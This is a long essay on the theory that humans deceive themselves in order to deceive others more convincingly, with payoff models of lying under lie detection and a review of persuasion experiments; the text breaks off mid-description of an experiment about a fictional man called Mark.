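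A speaker might also avoid the cues without believing anything false. In a commentary on the 2011 article, the psychologist David Dunning proposed that people may deceive others better by not caring about the truth. A seller who has never thought about the gearbox can say "it runs fine" without having to suppress a contrary belief. She is still claiming more than she believes, so a perfect mismatch detector would flag her, but a human listener might notice nothing odd. Vrij's commentary added that self-deception is only one way to become a good liar. Trivers's explanation requires self-deception to have fewer drawbacks than practice and indifference or to be more reliable, and the 2011 article doesn't directly show either.

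The fifth premise concerns the consequences of being wrong. One of Trivers's own examples is an Air Florida flight that crashed just after taking off from Washington in January 1982, killing both pilots and most of the passengers. According to Trivers, the captain had played down the danger beforehand, and during take-off he explained away the warning signs that his co-pilot pointed out.

Von Hippel and Trivers accept that self-deception does harm. It could still have evolved if its benefits outweighed the harm on average, and the harm often falls on someone else. Trivers told Cook that the planners of the 2003 Iraq war avoided preparing for the occupation of Baghdad because such planning would have drawn attention to the war's costs and uncertainties. Other people suffered most of the consequences. Whether the benefits exceed the harm in a particular case can be calculated with formal models.

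Von Hippel and Trivers claim two further benefits, and both hold up better than the original one against the evidence on lie detection. The first is a lighter mental load. A person who believes her story doesn't have to keep track of a second one, which saves effort whether or not anyone is watching her. Some of that saving may be lost because it can take effort to avoid the evidence, as when a seller has to keep herself from opening an inspection report.

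The second benefit of self-deception is milder punishment if the truth comes out. People resent a lie more than a mistake, so a seller who honestly thought the gearbox was sound may lose the sale but keep the friendship. If most lies are discovered through facts, as Park and colleagues found, this benefit could matter more than hiding nervousness. But a liar can also say "I honestly thought it was fine". Self-deception earns milder treatment only if the listener can tell it from lying, although by then she may have more evidence, such as an old text message about a grinding noise. She may also blame the self-deceiver for ignoring a noise that anyone else would have had checked.

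Von Hippel and Trivers separately claim that people who overrate themselves gain social advantages by showing more confidence than they have grounds for. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson reported that other people see the overconfident as more competent and give them higher status, according to Scientific American. This benefit doesn't require listeners to detect lies, because they take confidence as a sign of ability. A good actor could fake confidence, so self-deception has an advantage only if real confidence is more convincing or easier to keep up for years.

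### Rival explanations

Mercier thinks self-deception has no function. In his commentary, he argued that the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe are by-products of other features of the mind: a tendency to self-enhance, the confirmation bias built into reasoning, and people's lack of access to their own unconscious processes. He told Scientific American that he also dislikes the term "self-deception", because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another part.

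If Mercier is right, people should be biased even when they have no audience and nothing to gain from persuading anyone. Confirmation bias should also protect gloomy or useless beliefs as readily as flattering ones. The Princeton students who misjudged Korean characters to match their own guesses fit this account fairly well, since they had nobody to convince. Trivers's supporters can reply that a habit that evolved for use in company may persist when people are alone, but this makes the theory harder to test. The detection theory, unlike the by-product account, should predict that bias grows when people have someone to fool and when that person is likely to catch them. This is why the psychologists Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang later varied the listener's status in their experiments.

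An older view in psychology is that people overrate themselves because it feels good or keeps them motivated. Scientific American describes two evolutionary objections. Feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and people could have evolved to be more motivated without the disadvantages of a distorted picture of reality. Neither objection is decisive, because evolution often produces clumsy solutions and good moods may be useful. Von Hippel and Trivers themselves cite an experiment by Sheldon Cohen and colleagues in which people with a positive emotional style were more resistant to illness after researchers exposed them to a virus.

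The comfort explanation predicts the most self-deception where the truth hurts most, for example after a frightening diagnosis, whether or not the person ever discusses it. It also predicts that self-deceivers will be happier, while the motivation explanation predicts that they will perform better. The detection theory doesn't require either result.

Von Hippel and collaborators tested these predictions together by following almost 1,000 Australian high-school boys for two years. Scientific American reports that boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability or intelligence didn't later have better mental health, or better athletic or academic performance. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability did become more popular, but those who were overconfident about their intelligence didn't. The researchers suggest that teenage boys may have cared less about intelligence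 than about sport.

This is evidence against the comfort and motivation explanations, at least for these boys, and it supports the idea that overconfidence brings social rewards. It is much weaker evidence that lie detection favours self-deception, because the study didn't show that the popular boys had persuaded anyone of something false, or that their classmates would have caught them bluffing. Boys who act confidently may be popular just because they are more fun to be around.

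The last rival explanation treats some false beliefs as signals of loyalty to a group. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues in *Beliefs as Signals* (2017) that beliefs can serve to tell other people about the believer. Supporters of a political party can signal their loyalty by accepting an unlikely story about its opponents, because an outsider probably wouldn't accept it. An obviously true claim would be a poor signal, since everyone would accept it.

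The loyalty explanation therefore predicts false beliefs that the detection theory does not. Someone who wants to deceive an outsider should favour claims that the outsider will find plausible, while someone who wants to show loyalty may do better with claims that only the group accepts. The loyalty explanation also predicts that people will display these beliefs most to those who already share them, and will drop them when they change sides, even if the evidence stays the same. The two explanations overlap when the group watches for members who are only pretending. A member who really believes the story is then safer than one who merely repeats it, so the need to show loyalty can also favour self-deception as a way to avoid detection.

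## When believing a false claim pays better than lying or honesty

A liar risks being caught, while a self-deceiver risks acting on a false belief. Which risk is worse depends on how likely listeners are to catch a lie and how much harm the false belief does. The small model below illustrates this comparison with invented numbers.

Suppose a seller has a car with a faulty gearbox. If she admits the fault, her payoff is 0. If she lies and the buyer believes her, she gains G, the extra price of a sound car. If the buyer catches the lie, she loses L, perhaps through damage to her reputation. The buyer catches a lie with probability p, so on average lying pays

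(1 − p)G − pL.

She might instead come to believe that the gearbox is sound. The buyer then has no lie to catch, so she gains G for certain. But she also loses C by acting on the false belief, for example by driving the car somewhere she shouldn't and breaking down. Her net gain from self-deception is therefore G − C.

The payoff from lying can also be written as G − p(G + L). It follows that self-deception pays better than lying when

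C < p(G + L),

and better than honesty when

C < G.

A liar who gets caught loses the gain G and suffers the penalty L, so the risk of getting caught reduces the average gain from lying by p(G + L). For believing the claim to be better than lying, the harm from the false belief must be less than this reduction. For it to be better than honesty, the harm must also be less than G.

In this example, G is 10 and L is 5, in hundreds of dollars. The table compares a seller whose false belief would cost her 6 with one whose false belief would cost her 12.

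| Detection probability | Lying pays | Self-deception pays (C = 6) | Best choice if C = 6 | Self-deception pays (C = 12) | Best choice if C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Lie | −2 | Lie |
| 0.2 | 7 | 4 | Lie | −2 | Lie |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | Lie or self-deceive | −2 | Lie |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4 | Self-deceive | −2 | Lie |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 | Self-deceive | −2 | Lie or be honest |
| 0.8 | −2 | 4 | Self-deceive | −2 | Be honest |
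| 1 | −5 | 4 | Self-deceive | −2 | Be honest |

When C is 6, the seller switches from lying to self-deception as detection improves past p = 0.4, and no further improvement makes her honest. When C is 12, she switches from lying to honesty at p = 2/3. Good enough detection stops her lying in both cases, but it makes her honest only if the false belief costs more than the claim earns.

Harsher punishment for lying doesn't change this. If L rises from 5 to 20, the seller with C = 6 gives up lying at p = 0.2 instead of 0.4, but she still switches to self-deception. A warranty would work better. If she had to pay 5 towards repairing a faulty gearbox regardless of what she had believed, self-deception would pay 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, and she would do best to admit the fault if detection were good enough.

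The payoffs in the table are best understood as showing which habits of mind would tend to spread, through natural selection or learning, if people faced the same situation many times. A seller can't use them to decide to deceive herself, because if she knows how her false belief will harm her, she already knows that it is false. The cost C also varies a lot, since a seller who drives the car through the mountains all winter has much more time to act on her mistake than one who hands it over tomorrow.

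The model overstates the advantage of self-deception because it assumes that listeners never doubt a sincere speaker. If they disbelieve sincere claims with probability f, and a speaker they wrongly suspect also loses L, self-deception does better than lying only when C is below (p − f)(G + L). Bond and DePaulo found that people disbelieved 47% of lies and 39% of honest statements. At those rates, the limit on C is 0.08 × 15 = 1.2, so against ordinary listeners a false belief is worthwhile as protection from detection only if it does the speaker very little harm.

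With a perfect detector, p is 1 and f is 0, so self-deception is better than lying for any C below 15 and better than honesty for any C below 10. It is therefore the best choice for any C below 10, compared with a limit of 1.2 for human listeners. Two other things could raise the limit for human listeners. If lying takes effort, a speaker who believes her claim saves that effort. If belief also makes her more persuasive, a possibility experimenters have tested by paying people to persuade others, she gains more than an undetected liar.

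### What a sincere claim is worth to the listener

So far G has been fixed, but a sensible buyer will pay less for a sincere claim if many sincere sellers are wrong. Suppose detection is perfect, so that nobody lies. Let q be the share of sellers whose cars really are sound, and let s be the share of the other sellers who deceive themselves. The rest admit the fault. By Bayes' rule, a sincere claim that the car is sound is true with probability

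q / (q + (1 − q)s).

If q is 0.4 and s is 0.25, the probability is 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. If every seller with a faulty car deceives herself, s is 1 and the probability falls to 0.4, the share of sound cars, so the buyer learns nothing from the seller's sincerity.

Now suppose a buyer who is certain the car is sound pays 10 extra, and a less certain buyer pays proportionally less. The next table shows the results for the seller whose false belief costs 6.

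| Share of faulty-car sellers who deceive themselves | Chance that a sincere claim is true | What the claim earns | Self-deception pays (C = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

Self-deception pays less as it becomes more common. Here it stops spreading when about 44% of the sellers with faulty cars believe their cars are sound, because beyond that point honesty pays better. Sellers with sound cars bear much of the harm, since their true claims now earn 6 instead of 10.

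If the false belief costs less than 4, buyers never discount claims enough to deter sellers from adopting it. Every seller then sincerely says "sound", and each claim earns 4. A true claim would earn the same if everyone lied and buyers had no detector, so even a perfect mismatch detector doesn't help buyers in this case.

All this assumes that buyers know how common self-deception is. If buyers treat passing a lie detector test as proof that the car is sound, they will keep paying 10, and self-deception will be profitable for every seller whose false belief costs less than 10.

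### Animals that believe their own bluffs

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected to Trivers's theory, arguing that self-deceivers lose more than they gain, which in the model above would mean that C is greater than G. Byrne and Kurland took up the dispute in *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (2001), using a model of the mind as a set of separate modules, adapted from one by Marvin Minsky.

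Ramirez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, simulated animals that bluff. One animal owns a resource worth r, and a challenger arrives. If both fight, each loses an amount c and the stronger one takes the resource. Every animal has an internal bias, which makes it act as if it were stronger or weaker than it is, and an external bias, which changes how strong it looks to opponents. It also misjudges its opponent's strength by a random amount. It fights only if it estimates its chance of winning at more than c/r, because above that level an animal gains more than it loses from fighting, on average.

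The simulation represents Trivers's premise as a penalty for conscious deception. The penalty grows with the gap between an animal's display and what it believes about itself, so an animal that believes its own bluff incurs none. A separate penalty for any false display keeps the bluffs from growing without limit. Ramirez and Marshall started with 500 animals with random biases and ran the simulation for 5,000 generations, with more successful animals more likely to leave copies of themselves.

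When conscious deception carried a penalty, the internal and external biases evolved to be nearly equal if the resource was valuable enough relative to the loss from a fight and the animals were poor enough at judging each other's strength. If they judged strength well and the resource was worth far more than the loss from a fight, a gap between belief and display could persist. A small gap could also mean that an animal was honest, but under the same two conditions that made the biases nearly equal, the internal biases were generally larger than in runs without bluffing. This suggests that the animals were deceiving themselves to support their bluffs.

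Critics had argued that an animal that overrates itself will get hurt when an opponent challenges it, but in the simulation, self-deception can survive even when fights are harmful. However, none of the simulated animals can detect a lie. Ramirez and Marshall instead assume that conscious deception harms the deceiver, so their results can't show whether lying really harms animals or people that much.

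Some of the bias in these simulations has nothing to do with deception. In a simpler version without bluffing, the challenger always fights and only the owner chooses whether to fight. Suppose the resource is worth 4, a fight costs 1 and the owner's error in judging strength has the same spread as the real differences between animals. An unbiased owner fights whenever it puts its chance of winning above 25%. It therefore fights many slightly stronger opponents and loses to all of them, because the stronger animal always wins. It fights in 75% of encounters, wins in 50% and earns 1.25 on average. An owner that underrates its strength by the right amount avoids the losing fights and earns 1.5.

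In that case underconfidence is the best bias. Overconfidence helps only when the resource is worth between one and two times the cost of a fight. Ramirez and Marshall's comparisons between runs measure the size of the internal biases but not their direction, so "more self-deception" doesn't necessarily mean more of the flattering kind that Trivers wanted to explain.

### False beliefs that change what a rival does

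A false belief can also benefit the person who holds it when nobody is lying. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020) studies games in which a player misjudges what the opponent will do, and the opponent adjusts to the resulting behaviour. In the paper's equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given what they believe, and neither could do better with a different bias.

Their simplest example has two firms that sell the same product. Each chooses a quantity between 0 and 1, production is free, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms judge each other correctly, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the first firm's managers are instead convinced that the rival will produce nothing, they produce 1/2, the best quantity for a firm with no competitor. The rival sees that they won't produce less and cuts its own output to 1/4. The deluded firm then earns 1/8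 instead of 1/9.

The first firm gains only if the rival responds by producing less. If the rival had kept producing 1/3, the price would have fallen to 1/6 and the first firm would have earned 1/12. In units of 1/72, the firm starts with a profit of 8, loses 2 by acting on a false belief and gains 3 when the rival cuts its output, which leaves it with 9. This is the same comparison between C and G as in the seller's case, with C = 2 and G = 3. If both firms believed that the other would produce nothing, each would produce 1/2, the price would be zero and neither would earn anything.

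The bias helps only if the managers are really committed to their belief and the rival can tell. Heller and Winter suggest that people can commit themselves by reading only one side's newspapers, following an ideology or having a naive or narcissistic personality, all of which others can often see. Most of their results assume that players nearly always recognise a biased opponent.

Heller and Winter also find that biased beliefs don't help in some games. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium with biased beliefs gives a player more than accurate beliefs would. Biased beliefs also don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by defecting whatever they think the other will do. But when two shops compete on price, wishful thinking can help both. A shop that overestimates its rival's prices will set high prices itself, and the rival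 can then charge more too.

This advantage differs from the one Trivers had in mind. The rival firm retreats because it correctly understands that the other firm's managers are deluded, whereas the car buyer loses money because he shares the seller's mistake. A lie detector that confirmed the managers' sincerity would help them by proving that they were not bluffing.

### A sender who always knows the truth

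The sender in Min and Ederer's model of persuasion cannot deceive herself. She commits in advance to a policy that the receiver knows, and she lies more as detection improves. Up to a point, better detection does not help the receiver.

Suppose a dealer has 90 cars, 30 of them sound, and wants to sell as many as possible. Buyers will buy any car that has at least a 50% chance of being sound. The table applies Min and Ederer's formulas to this case.

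| Detection probability | Faulty cars she calls "sound" | Of these, flagged as lies | Faulty cars sold | Total cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 75% | 56 | 42 | 18 | 48 |

Without a detector, the seller can lie about 30 of the 60 faulty cars before buyers stop trusting her. When a detector catches a quarter of her lies, the claims it doesn't flag become more believable, so she can lie about ten more cars. Buyers still end up with 30 faulty cars. The detector starts to protect them only when it catches more than half of the lies.

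Beyond that point, her best policy is to also call some sound cars "faulty". At 75% detection, she does this with 16 of her 30 sound cars. The detector flags 12 of these statements as lies, so buyers know those cars are sound. Buyers can't distinguish the other four from four faulty cars that she has described honestly, so they see even odds and buy all eight. It is hard to imagine a real dealer doing this, although Min and Ederer find that their main results still hold when the detector sometimes gives false alarms.

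The result that better detection leads to more lying also depends on the dealer's commitment to her policy. Min and Ederer noted in a 2022 version of their paper that better detection leads to more truth-telling in a model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, where the sender makes no such commitment. A private seller with one car seems closer to that sender than to a dealer with a known policy.

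Because this dealer always knows which cars are faulty, a perfect detector would cut her sales to the 30 sound cars. But if her salespeople believed that 30 of the faulty cars were sound, they would describe 60 cars as sound and be right about half. A perfect mismatch detector would flag nothing, and buyers would still buy all 60. Self-deception could thus undo the whole benefit of perfect detection, and the dealer would profit if the false beliefs cost her less than the extra sales earned.

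A dealer might get the same result without self-deception by controlling what she learns. Luo and Rozenas (2025), in *Lying in persuasion*, study speakers who choose what information to collect and can then misreport it. When the speaker's and the audience's interests differ enough, the speaker collects the same information as someone who couldn't lie, and reports it truthfully. The dealer could, for instance, order a quick inspection that passes every sound car and half of the faulty ones. She could then truthfully say of 60 cars, "It passed inspection." Buyers who knew how lax the inspection was would still buy all 60, and a mismatch detector would flag nothing. She would also avoid most of the harm of a false belief, because she would know that a car that passed was as likely to be faulty as sound.

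### Forecasts of a world with reliable lie detectors

Several writers have suggested that people who can't get away with lying will deceive themselves. In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) says he thinks many of people's existing biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. In the seller's model, a strong desire to look good means a large G, and a limited ability to lie means a high p or a lot of effort. All of these favour self-deception over lying.

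Given the numbers for human listeners, this explanation is plausible only for false beliefs that do little harm to the people who hold them. Overrating one's own sense of humour does almost no harm, so even a small reduction in the risk of looking like a liar might outweigh it. But people also have little to gain from such boasts, and little to lose if nobody believes them. The explanation depends on the size of C relative to G + L, and it is hard to say whether everyday vanity meets the condition.

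The economist Robin Hanson argued in *A World Without Lies* that better lie detection would reward self-deception. David Friedman, another economist, came to the question through his fantasy novel *Salamander*, in which some mages can tell whether a speaker believes what he is saying. He expects that a cheap and reliable machine with the same ability would make trade easier and firms more efficient. A customer still wouldn't know whether a supplier's product was good, but would know whether the supplier thought so. Friedman adds that the machine would create opportunities for people who are good at believing what they want to believe, especially politicians.

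The model supports both of Friedman's predictions. A supplier who wrongly believes in his product may have to refund customers and may be left with stock he can't sell. His false belief is expensive, so a good detector is likely to make him honest. A politician who wrongly believes that a tax cut will pay for itself bears only a tiny part of the cost if it doesn't, and the belief may win her an election. Her C is close to zero and her G is large, so self-deception benefits her unless voters learn to give sincerity less weight.

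A lie detector could reward politicians for self-deception, or plain error, without changing what any of them believe. Suppose ten people want to be a party's candidate, and all of them say the tax cut will pay for itself, though only two believe it. A perfect lie detector would expose the other eight. The party would then choose one of the two believers, and voters would hear the same false claim from someone sincere.

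A more optimistic contributor to Edge's annual question predicted that a true lie detector would change almost everything, with the greatest effects once detectors were affordable and unobtrusive. The prediction seems most likely to hold for questions about what the speaker has recently done. A man who lost money at a casino last night can hardly persuade himself by morning that he was at home, so with a good detector he will have to tell the truth or refuse to answer. He can much more easily believe that he will win the money back.

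## Experiments in which people are paid to persuade

When von Hippel and Trivers set out their theory in 2011, they acknowledged that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. The economists van der Weele and Schwardmann write in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that they saw this as a call to investigate the question. They began designing experiments independently, before a mutual friend brought them together.

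These experiments have to show both that the prospect of persuading someone makes people more confident and that the extra confidence makes them more persuasive. Either could be true without the other. Job applicants might become more confident before an interview and gain nothing by it, or confident applicants might do well even though the prospect of the interview did not make them confident.

### An intelligence test and an interview

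In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) looked for both effects among 288 participants in Munich, most of them students. Each participant had ten minutes to solve 15 Raven matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. A computer sorted the participants into anonymous groups of four. The two best scorers in each group earned €2, but nobody learned the results until the end.

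After the test, half of the participants learned that they would be "contestants". They would meet four "employers" face to face, and could earn €15 by convincing an employer that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, the control group, heard nothing about interviews at this point. Everyone then privately reported how likely they thought it was that they were in the top two.

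Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50%. The control group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%, so both groups were overconfident. The gap of 4.2 percentage points between them hardly changes after allowing for differences in test scores. The contestants gave their estimates before speaking to any employer, so the prospect of persuading must have been enough to raise those estimates.

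On its own, this result is fragile. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 8.4 points. One member of the control group reported a 5% chance of being in the top two, and without that person the difference is no longer statistically significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele see no clear reason to exclude this person, who really wasn't in the top two. Their hypothesis predicts that such realism will be rarer among people about to persuade someone. But even if the true effect is as large as they found, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

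They therefore repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people. The control group averaged 54.4%, and the participants who knew about the interviews averaged 60.8%. Combining the two experiments gives a gap of about six points, with a confidence interval from three to nine. The gap is now unlikely to be due to chance, although the same researchers ran both experiments and recruited from the same pool of students.

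The contestants might have had other reasons to think well of themselves. Employers earned money for spotting the real top scorers, so contestants who had done well were more likely to get the €15. This gave contestants more reason than the control group to hope they had done well. They might also have wanted to feel less guilty about exaggerating, or to seem consistent to the experimenters. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for each of these motives in the larger experiment and found no evidence of them. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that the effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would help in the interview. In the published article, they call the evidence for a persuasion motive suggestive, which seems right.

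### Why the participants bet on themselves

Schwardmann and van der Weele had the contestants bet on how well they had done, for a prize of €3, instead of simply asking them. The bet was meant to discourage contestants from boasting, or from practising the line they planned to use on the employers.

Participants stated the probability at which they would be equally happy with two bets. One bet paid out if they had scored in the top two, and the other was a lottery with that probability of winning. The computer then drew a probability at random. If this was higher than the participant's number, she played a lottery with that chance of winning. If it was lower, she won the prize only if she had scored in the top two.

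Suppose a contestant privately thinks she has a 55% chance of being in the top two but reports 75%. If the computer draws 65%, she is left with a bet on herself that she expects to win 55% of the time, when an honest answer would have given her a lottery with a 65% chance. Reporting too low a number can hurt her in the opposite way. If b is her real belief, r is her report and the draw is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, her chance of winning as she sees it is

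(1 + b²)/2 − (r − b)²/2.

The report r appears only in the second term, which is zero when r equals b, so her best report is her real belief, whether or not she likes taking risks. Payment for accuracy can therefore separate belief from boasting, because a boast she doesn't believe lowers her expected winnings, while someone who has come to believe the same high number expects no loss from reporting it.

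The method's weakness is that small exaggerations cost almost nothing. Overstating by 20 points costs an average of six cents, or 2% of the prize, and overstating by six points, the gap between the groups, costs about half a cent. A contestant who had already decided to tell employers "80%" and felt awkward about entering a lower number could have entered 80% and lost very little. The instructions stressed that no other participant would ever see the reports, which removes one reason to boast, but the experimenters would see them.

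For the same reason, a contestant who really did become overconfident lost very little. If she had sincerely raised her belief by six points instead of overstating it, the bet would still have cost her only about half a cent. She would have come out ahead if her new confidence raised her chance of winning the €15 by even one in two thousand. In the seller's model, this means C was tiny and the possible gain was large. The experiment therefore tests self-deception where it ought to be most common, and we can't assume that people would do the same when a false belief could cost them a car.

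Another problem is that people may enjoy betting on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, compared the method used in Munich with one of their own. In the Munich method, participants effectively choose between a bet on their own performance and a random draw. In the new method, they choose between bets on their performance in two different tasks, so either choice is a bet on themselves. The older method produced reports 18% higher than people's true beliefs. Motives other than money accounted for 68% of what would normally look like overconfidence. With the new method, people put their chance of finishing in the top half at 54% on average, not far above the 50% that accurate beliefs would give.

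Their model describes this as a bonus that people feel when they win through their own performance. If the bonus is worth a fraction k of the prize, a person's best report under the older method is no longer b but

r = (1 + k)b.

With k at 0.18, someone who believes she has a 50% chance reports 59%. This could explain all of the control group's apparent overconfidence in Munich. It matters less for the difference between the groups, because both were measured the same way. If k was 0.18 for everyone, the true gap in the first experiment was 3.6 points instead of 4.2. To explain the whole gap without any difference in belief, the contestants' k would have to be about 0.27. That is possible, since someone preparing to sell herself may find a bet on herself more attractive, but it requires an extra assumption.

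Explaining the payments to participants may also make their answers less truthful. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* reports that information about the incentives had this effect under another well-regarded method. The Munich participants spent 15 minutes learning their method, and the experimenters told them that honest reports would maximise their chance of winning. It isn't clear whether this made their reports less truthful, but if it did, it should have affected both groups.

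### What the coloured balls show

Even if confident people are more persuasive, their confidence may not be the cause. They may be better looking or more outgoing, or they may really have done better on the test. So Schwardmann and van der Weele needed to make some contestants more confident than others for reasons unrelated to the contestants themselves.

Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two virtual urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. The contestants knew this, so a black ball was good news, but the ball's color was misleading a quarter of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 60% sure of being in the top two should become 82% sure after seeing a black ball and only 33% sure after seeing a red one.

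Among contestants who really were in the top two, chance alone decided who saw black and who saw red, and the same was true among those who weren't. Comparing people within each group therefore holds performance fixed, and looks and personality should on average be the same whichever colour people saw. If those who saw black then do better in the interviews, the good news must have caused it.

The interviews worked like speed dating. Former members of the control group acted as employers, and each sat behind a partition with four contestants in turn. When a bell rang, the contestant said one sentence giving the percentage chance that she had been in the top two, and she was free to exaggerate. The employer then had a few seconds to study her face and body language before the bell rang again. Afterwards, the employers estimated the probability that each contestant had been in the top two,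 and could win €10 through the same kind of bet that the contestants had made on themselves. A contestant earned the €15 if a randomly chosen employer had given her one of the two highest ratings.

The main results come from 384 interviews with 96 contestants. A black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.7 percentage points, after allowing for whether the contestant was actually in the top two. Schwardmann and van der Weele used the balls to isolate the effect of confidence, and estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the effect could be large or very small.

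Confident contestants might have done better just by stating higher numbers, which any liar could do. But private confidence still seemed to matter when contestants stated the same number, with each extra point of private confidence raising the estimate by 0.29 points. If two contestants both said "80%", but one believed it and the other privately put her chances at 50%, the believer would get an estimate almost nine points higher. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing a sincere speaker with a bluffer, and it fits Trivers's claim that people can't fake confidence convincingly. The 0.29 figure is less certain than the overall effect because the contestants chose their own numbers, and it also has a wide confidence interval.

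The comparison also assumes that the balls influenced employers only through the contestants' beliefs. Contestants could not mention the ball, because they said only the one sentence. But good news can also improve people's mood, and employers may respond better to cheerful contestants, in which case mood would explain some of the effect.

A further limit is that contestants who became more confident after a black ball weren't deceiving themselves, because the ball was evidence that they had done well, and most of them had. The interviews therefore show that sincere confidence persuades, while the comparison between contestants and controls shows that the prospect of an interview raises confidence. To conclude that self-deception helps people persuade, we have to assume that confidence with no evidence behind it works equally well on employers. If it does, a rise of four to six points in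 confidence would raise an employer's estimate by between one and two points. That might decide a close contest for a job, but it wouldn't make a poor candidate convincing.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tried to test whether better lie detection would change the result. In a third of the sessions, employers spent three minutes on a tutorial about signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from real performance. Taken at face value, the trained employers ignored confidence and recognised the better performers, but Schwardmann and van der Weele consider these data difficult to interpret and report them only for disclosure.

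The contestants in those sessions didn't know about the tutorial, so it couldn't have affected how much they deceived themselves. In other sessions, the researchers warned the contestants that employers had received this training. These sessions could have shown whether people deceive themselves more when they expect better lie detection. The published article leaves them out, explaining that commentators and referees considered them a separate question.

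### Choosing which answers to check

The Munich experiments don't show how the contestants became more confident. The contestants had just taken the test and had received no feedback, so they could reinterpret only their memory of how it went. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), including von Hippel, gave people more than their memory to interpret. The team registered its hypotheses in advance.

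In one experiment, 600 Americans recruited online answered 30 general-knowledge questions, with 15 seconds for each. They then did two tasks. In one, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and what share of the other participants they had beaten, with bonuses for the most accurate estimates. In the other, they wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, with bonuses of the same size for the most successful essays. Half made the estimates first and half wrote the essay first, and nobody knew what the second task would be until they had finished the first.

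The two groups had nearly identical scores. Those who wrote the essay first gave higher estimates of their scores, by 0.82 of a question relative to their actual scores. They also overrated their rank by 23 percentage points, compared with 19 for the other group. This supports the claim that having to persuade people raises confidence.

But "overconfidence" is an odd word for part of this result, because both groups underestimated their scores, by 1.4 questions in the accuracy-first group and 0.6 in the essay-first group. The essay-first group, who had been trying to impress reviewers, therefore judged their scores more accurately than the accuracy-first group did, though they judged their rank less accurately.

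The result is also harder to interpret than the one from Munich because the essay-first group gave its estimates after writing the essays. Someone who has just spent several minutes arguing that she did well may have convinced herself, or may hesitate to contradict what she wrote. Either could raise her estimate even if the prospect of persuading had no effect on her beliefs before she started writing.

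This problem doesn't affect people's choice of which information to look at, because they made it before starting either task. Some participants received no feedback, some saw whether they had been right on ten representative questions, and the rest could pick any ten questions to check. Soldà and colleagues then repeated this last version in a laboratory with 100 students in Brisbane, and another 100 as reviewers. The table covers the participants who picked their own questions.

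| Participants | Correct in the whole test | Correct among the ten they checked | Average error in estimating their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, accuracy first | 79% | 67% | 1.4 questions too low |
| Online, essay first | 80% | 80% | 0.3 too low |
| Students, accuracy first | 67% | 62% | 1.6 too low |
| Students, essay first | 63% | 75% | 1.3 too high |

In both experiments, the essay-first group was more likely than the accuracy-first group to check questions they had got right. Online, though, the ten questions they checked were a fair sample of their performance, and the groups differed because people in the accuracy-first group checked questions they had more often got wrong. That could be a sensible way to learn, since checking an answer one is already sure of teaches little. Only the students in the essay-first group chose a flattering sample, and only they overestimated their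 scores.

Even these students seem to have allowed for some of the bias in their sample. If they had assumed the ten questions were typical, they would have estimated their scores at 22 or 23 out of 30. They actually estimated about 20 on average, and their average score was 19.

Soldà and colleagues also expected the effect on confidence to grow as people gained more freedom to choose their feedback, but the online experiment gave no clear evidence of this. If self-deception depends mainly on selective search, more freedom should have increased the effect. However, each version had fewer than 200 participants, which may have been too few to show a difference.

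The evidence that the added confidence persuaded reviewers is weaker. When participants picked their own questions, reviewers credited the essay-first group with about one more correct answer than the accuracy-first group, although the two groups scored almost the same. If confidence explains the whole difference, each extra answer that participants believed was correct raised reviewers' guesses by about 0.6 answers. The effect was statistically significant among the students and in the combined data, but not in the online sample.

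This calculation depends on the assumption that the order of the tasks changed the reviewers' guesses only by changing the writers' confidence. The coloured ball in Munich could hardly have influenced an employer except through confidence or perhaps mood, but the order of the tasks could easily have had other effects. A participant who had checked ten answers and found eight of them correct could put that in her essay, and it would impress a reviewer whether or not she felt confident. Writing the essay second, after a task that rewarded accuracy, might also have made people more modest or more tired. Soldà and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that the assumption is restrictive, and in the abstract of the published version they describe the effect on persuasiveness as "suggestive evidence".

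### Choosing when to stop watching

People may find it easier to be vague about their own abilities than about, say, the gearbox of a car they are selling, so the effect may not extend beyond self-assessment. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied beliefs about another person.

Scientific American describes one experiment in which 306 people online wrote a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. They could earn a bonus for an effective speech. Some had to present Mark as likeable, some as unlikeable, and the rest had to convey whatever impression they had formed. To learn about him, they watched short videos and could stop after any of them. For some people, the early videos showed Mark recycling or returning a wallet, and the later ones showed him catcalling or punching a friend. For others, the bad behaviour came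 first.

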